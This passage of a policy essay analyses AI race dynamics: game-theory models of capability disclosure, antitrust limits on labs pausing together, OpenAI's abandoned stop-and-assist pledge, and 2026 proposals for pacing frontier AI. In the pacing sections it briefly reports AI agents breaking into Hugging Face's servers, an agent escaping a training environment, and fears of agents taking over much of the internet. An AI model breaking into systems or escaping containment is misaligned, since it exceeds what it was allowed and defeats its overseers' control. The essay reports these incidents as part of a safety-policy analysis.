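| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes every case safer. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but frontier labs already know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns matter more. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Publishing is therefore riskier in three of the five rows,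 but safer in the fourth, where enmity is low and skill matters less.

Much of the danger comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest between two states that luck can decide:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

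The more decisive a race is, the more a small sacrifice of safety can change who wins, so close rivals in a decisive race sacrifice a great deal of safety. In one worked case with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information until m, the measure of decisiveness, reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. They conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and can be harmful in the final stages.

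They wrote in 2023 that experts thought human-level AI was decades away, which made openness look like the better policy. If human-level AI is now a year or two away, the race may have reached the stage at which openness is dangerous. But nobody has measured m for AI, and the labs often overtake one another, which suggests that small leads do not yet matter much.

Secrecy can also make a rival race harder, because the rival may assume the worst. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that by the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A lab that hints at a major secret advance could likewise push its rivals to race harder.

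The paper also formalizes the problem of sharing too little. In the basic model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts equally, each side keeps less of the benefit of its own caution. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, this cuts the safety each side chooses by 45%, unless that level would otherwise have been at or near the maximum.

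### Giving rivals the method

Bostrom's main worry is that openness about code and science would bring competitors closer together in the last stages before superintelligence. Suppose a leader needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling its AI. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but in a close race the delay would let a less careful rival finish first. A leader with no margin also can't adopt a safety measure that makes its AI run much more slowly without falling behind.

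Bostrom considers sharing safety techniques clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, partly because outsiders can correct a lab's wishful thinking. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can test more directly. He also notes that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But a lab could start open and close up later, so early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share those benefits.

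Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about sharing capabilities. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that those without nuclear weapons don't build them. In the model, two states build up knowledge over many rounds, and at some unknown point a discovery produces a transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both. The leader offers the follower a bargain like the IAEA's. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, and in return the follower does no research. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

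If the leader shares its discoveries and the follower stops researching in return, the follower gets new technology without paying to develop it, and the leader no longer has to fear losing. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting. The gap between them stays the same, so the follower could always start racing again, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Paying the follower in cash often works less well, because the leader would pull further ahead until it had no reason to go on paying. A follower that expected this would refuse the deal.

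When the benefits of winning are high, the bargain often holds only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. At one discovery, the follower would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 for both states, the leader had too little to fear from a race and would not share at any gap. They also found that some bargains hold even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating.

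Bostrom expects shared methods to tighten the race because he assumes the recipients will use them to compete. Stafford and Trager assume the recipients will give up competing in order to keep receiving the methods, so they expect sharing to stop the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, supports some of Bostrom's caution about sharing. When the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up could lead it to use the technology.

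Stafford and Trager also explain why information is more useful in their model than in that of Armstrong and colleagues. In a one-time race, a team can use what it learns only to decide how many corners to cut on safety. Over many rounds, it can also use that information to detect and punish cheating, which makes promises more credible.

Today's frontier labs would find the bargain hard to copy. It involves only two players, and a lab that made such a deal with Google would still have to worry about Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are also so close that either might prefer its chances in a race. A deal between a clear leader and a follower looks more plausible, but if both were American companies, a promise by one to stop its research could break the law.

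### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause in developing new models could look like one.

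A lab that publishes a safety technique on its own has made no agreement, so this is the safest way to share. The risk rises as labs promise each other more:

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| One lab publishes a technique or pauses by itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Labs test each other's models for safety | Probably the rule of reason |
| Each lab signs a contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct pact, but still risky |
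| Labs agree to stop training or releasing models | Could be illegal per se |
| A leader shares technology if a follower stops its research | Could be illegal per se, for the same reason |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are evidence of an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused.

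Lawfare argued in March 2026 that fear of a lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would have allowed. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the 2025 tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, which covered only models already released. Antitrust worries may have been one reason for that limit, but both companies also had a commercial reason to hide unreleased models.

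Official advice is hard to get in time. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They are now working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency to review a plan, but Just Security reports that an answer often takes months. Rivals may have caught up by then. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked the agencies to create safe harbours, which are types of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that the agencies would promise not to challenge.

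In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller disagrees that the labs need new antitrust protection, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

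AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These critics have a point, since the leading companies would gain most from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. But an exemption could be limited to shared safety research.

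On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but say a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, and supportive replies that the other three companies' leaders posted the same day.

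*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the antitrust complaint relies on public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company would not wait for one. If a court treated such an exchange as an agreement, labs would have to be careful even about answering one another in public. Publishing a safety technique would still carry much less legal risk than endorsing a rival's plan to slow down, because publishing doesn't reduce what anyone can buy.

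Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach certain levels of danger. Labs that stopped would then be following the law, not conspiring. A rule requiring labs to publish their safety research, like the one the AI Futures Project has proposed, would protect them in the same way.

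## Does a rival's seriousness about safety change the decision?

A lab that trusts a rival's safety work has more reason to share discoveries with it. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with such a rival if the rival came close to building human-level AI. But there is no public case of a frontier lab giving a rival a capability discovery because it trusted the rival. Distrust has had more visible effects. It helped lead to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which added competitors to the race.

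### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

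The charter names nobody to judge whether a project is safety-conscious or how likely it is to succeed, so OpenAI's own leaders would decide. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to halt a business they also direct.

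The trigger is also hard to apply when labs are close together. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. When the leader has a better-than-even chance of finishing within two years, the follower's chance is probably only slightly lower. A strict reading of the promise would make the follower give up about two years before the finish because of a three-month gap. The follower could reasonably reply that nobody yet knows which lab will finish first.

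OpenAI's board considered something similar in November 2023, though in very different circumstances. After dismissing Altman, directors discussed merging with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk that he had opposed the idea and that it failed because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned. A board that tried to keep the 2018 promise would also need the cooperation of its staff, who could instead take their knowledge to another company.

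In April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that they no longer included the promise to step aside for another project. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guided its work. Altman did not formally repeal the charter. He promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles but did not explain this one. It is safest to assume that the promise no longer affects what OpenAI would do.

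A reasonable argument for dropping the commitment is that if OpenAI stopped and helped a rival finish, a single project would control the most powerful AI in the world. Desmarais quotes a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have it. The same concern would favour giving a discovery to several labs over giving it to one trusted lab. But a lab could also use this concern as an excuse for never stepping aside, and OpenAI was changing other commitments too. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

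### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has publicly promised to stop and help a rival. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has often said he would like the final steps towards AGI to be a joint scientific effort, like the European physics laboratory CERN. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he suggested that developers might stop improving their systems as they got close to AGI and bring in outside scientists, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, to study them. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. These are his personal views, and DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has not committed to act on them.

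In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train models beyond certain levels of danger without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had replaced this with a promise to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under this policy, Anthropic could continue if it was second, even if it thought the danger was just as great.

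The other two leading labs have similar conditions in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would have to announce the change and show that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only Google adopted them. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower the standards of all three labs, apart from its effect on what they share.

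### Trust favours sharing, but self-confidence favours secrecy

How much trust in a rival matters depends on the kind of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading lab puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it builds the first human-level AI. Sharing a capability discovery would raise a rival's chance of being first by ten percentage points and lower the leader's by the same amount. If the leader puts the risk from the rival's AI at 12%, sharing the discovery raises the overall risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If it thinks the rival is reckless and puts that risk at 40%, the overall risk rises by three points.

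Now suppose the discovery is a safety technique that would halve the danger of any AI that used it. The technique would lower the careful rival's risk by six points, from 12% to 6%. It would lower the reckless rival's risk by 20 points if that rival used it. If the chance of that were only one in three, the average reduction would still be nearly seven points. A lab therefore has a strong reason to keep capability discoveries from a rival it distrusts, but it may gain more by sharing a safety technique with that rival than with one it trusts.

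A lab must also consider that a rival could be sincere about safety and still let a discovery leak. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed a training run in late 2026 because it wanted better security than it had at the time. Another lab might therefore have hesitated to send Anthropic a dangerous method, even if it fully trusted Anthropic's intentions.

A lab's view of itself can matter as much as its view of its rivals. A lab that believes it is the most careful will think the world is safer if it wins, and that sharing any capability means giving it to someone more dangerous. That gives it a reason to withhold discoveries from everyone, including rivals it respects. If five labs each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. The belief also suits a lab's commercial interests, because the lab can describe keeping its advantage as good for humanity.

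Both effects could operate in the same lab. A leading lab might publish its safety tests, share warnings about attacks and support common rules while keeping its training methods secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave roughly this way now, though ordinary commercial motives would lead to much the same behaviour.

### How distrust created new labs

OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind. Altman told Musk in a May 2015 email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in court records from Musk's lawsuit.

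DeepMind gave Musk, an outsider, a close look at its safety plans, and he helped to found a competitor within months. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, he hosted the first meeting of an outside safety council for DeepMind at SpaceX in 2015. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, recalled that Musk came away thinking the council was a sham and that Google's leaders would not accept any limit on their power. Google's side may remember the meeting differently, and Musk's falling-out with Google's co-founder Larry Page also contributed to his decision.

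OpenAI first responded to distrust with openness, but its founders soon planned to limit it. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He argued that everyone should share in the benefits but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that openness would help with recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to answer Musk's complaint that it had abandoned its original mission. The exchange shows that the founders already intended to withhold important discoveries when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason for the secrecy that followed.

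The founders did not fully trust one another either. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship, and that for the same reason they did not want a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and later founded xAI.

Anthropic came out of a similar disagreement inside OpenAI. Lawfare writes that Amodei left because he feared OpenAI did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. It also quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. In his own accounts, Amodei puts more weight on trust. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave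 with people you trust. In 2025 he told the newsletter Big Technology that a company's leaders must be sincere, or the people working for them will be contributing to something bad. These accounts come from one side, and OpenAI's leaders have not publicly replied in detail.

Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI worsened again in 2026. In February, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on February 28. The Information obtained a memo in which Amodei told his staff that much of what OpenAI had agreed to was "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone.

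The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic has probably sped up AI development. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames their split for a race-like dynamic towards more powerful models, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the split. In 2022, Anthropic was holding back the first Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT that November after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic's restraint did not reassure OpenAI, which could not tell how long it would last.

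### How outsiders can judge seriousness

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Georgetown University researchers including Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, argued that a promise is more credible if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere company would be unwilling to make. It praised Anthropic for making such a sacrifice by holding Claude back. Altman complained to Toner that the paper harmed OpenAI, and this became one of the disputes that preceded his brief dismissal.

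For example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is serious about safety. If 95% of serious labs and 80% of unserious ones would publish a safety framework, seeing one raises that estimate only to 54%. If 30% of serious labs and 5% of unserious ones would delay a profitable model, seeing a delay raises it to 86%. But a lab can lose little by delaying if its chips or data were not ready. If 20% of unserious labs, rather than 5%, would announce a delay because of reasons like these, the estimate rises only to 60%.

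On this reasoning, safety frameworks are becoming less useful as evidence of good intentions. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one, so a careless lab will have one too. They are still useful for catching a lab that breaks its own rules. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the next year that the research team never received that much. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

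Independent ratings make labs easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks experts to grade companies on safety from their public documents and survey answers. In the December 2025 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers a D or lower. The grades suggest that the three leaders have more reason to trust one another than to trust the rest. But a company can improve its grade by disclosing more, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people, the part that matters most for human-level AI.

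Evaluators inside a company can check things that documents can't show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place among a bank's staff. An evaluator could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic had not started a particular training run, without revealing anything else about the run, so rivals could check each other's promises without seeing each other's secrets. The arrangement works only if evaluators can publish bad news, and a company that controls their reports could prevent that.

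Employees also know more than outsiders, and some say what they think when they leave. Days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic employee resigned and accused leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. But people who leave are more likely to be critical than those who stay, so one resignation is weak evidence of how a company compares with its rivals.

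### Pacing the frontier

In the second half of 2026, the labs had to show how far they trusted one another on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone could lose.

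The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. It avoided asking any company to go first. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, DeepMind's Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Sutskever, who now runs his own lab, warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has also left, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

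In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. Embedding evaluators was the only step Anthropic would take by itself.

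His rivals responded warmly the same day. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Four days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). So the talks began before the essay appeared, while the companies were competing fiercely for customers.

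None of these replies required a rival to slow down. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements and a shared way to report incidents. But the first goal it listed for the company was to get through the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. Amodei's first reason for alarm was this kind of automation.

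OpenAI did take some steps that put it at a disadvantage. It paused training after the Hugging Face breach in the summer, Axios reported. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost". An outsider would need to know how long the pause lasted and which work it stopped to judge how far it set OpenAI back. A pause after an accident is also weaker evidence of caution than one taken beforehand, because the company may have paused just to find out what went wrong.

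*OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. The delay could be a real sacrifice, since a listing would raise money for chips, but OpenAI may also have preferred not to face public investors during a run of security incidents. Anthropic was making similar arguments about caution but went ahead with its own listing two months later.

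### Shared limits instead of trust

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Altman and Brockman published their own proposal hours later. Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The law would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment.

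Altman and Brockman adopted Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their limits would restrict how far AI could exceed human ability, and could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

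OpenAI's 2018 charter required it to identify one rival that deserved its trust and then give up the race. The 2026 proposal would instead hold every lab to the same limits, so OpenAI would not need to trust Anthropic or xAI if it could verify their compliance. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not be left behind. But the proposal depends on someone judging whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, and labs that distrust each other will dispute that judgement. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute used for AI research. He thinks that contested judgements about risk are unavoidable at present, and that a government should make them because companies can't be trusted to weigh their own risks and benefits accurately.

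Amodei's theory of how labs influence one another, which he calls a "race to the top", doesn't require them to trust each other either. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

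That is a plausible way for safety practices to spread, and the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads, but Amodei acknowledges that by leading it accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to the "top", and that its idea of the top is badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would give rivals a misleading picture of what matters to recruits.

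Other critics see self-interest in the timing and content of these proposals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that Amodei's second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Rules that are expensive to follow would also hurt smaller competitors most. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for sounding as though somebody else were in charge of OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to its board. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that the appointment may have been for public relations. The Foundation had to add an independent director by late October anyway.

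Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and a company could sincerely want rules that also help it. A more useful test is whether a lab accepts disadvantages that its rivals don't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

### What Anthropic's delays would cost it

Anthropic's clearest unilateral step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley commented on the post that Anthropic was also moving a significant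 number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Six weeks would be 44% of the 96 days that another lab typically took to match a leading model between 2023 and 2026. But Anthropic delayed only one training run, and its other research continued. Its staff could keep improving the methods they would use when the run began. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive under each measure:

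| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of 96 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 2–3% |
| 14-day wait, up to the superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks | 15% |
| 14-day wait, up to top-expert-dominating AI | 4 weeks | 29% |
| 60–90-day wait, up to the superhuman AI researcher | 2 months | 63% |
| 60–90-day wait, up to top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | 110–160% |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. His figure for that delay refers to dangerous capabilities in general. The figures for the waiting periods assume that labs apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. In the longer version, they also assume that labs apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. The last column is a rough comparison, since the 96 days come from public models and leads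 may change once AI does most of the research.

On these estimates, the pretraining delay gives rivals almost no extra time to catch up in the race to human-level AI. It could still cost Anthropic a lot of money if its next product comes out six weeks late, so the delay is better as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than as a way to slow AI down. The six weeks could also be well spent if Anthropic uses them to make the model's weights harder to steal.

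The 14-day wait looks less impressive than a six-week delay but would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up alone, it would lose two to four weeks to its competitors, and Google has twice held the lead on the Epoch index for only about that long. Anthropic would then learn whether its rivals match its restraint or move ahead. For now it has committed only to an experiment, which it could end as soon as the wait began to hurt its competitive position.

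A lab would find it hard to keep up a wait of 60 to 90 days alone, because the wait could be longer than a typical lead. If the law required every American lab to wait, their order would stay roughly the same, and the main concern would be China. Chinese models have recently trailed by five to eight months, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between just under half and all of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs would have fewer American discoveries to copy.

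In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Even the five-month delay is less than half of one extra year. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.
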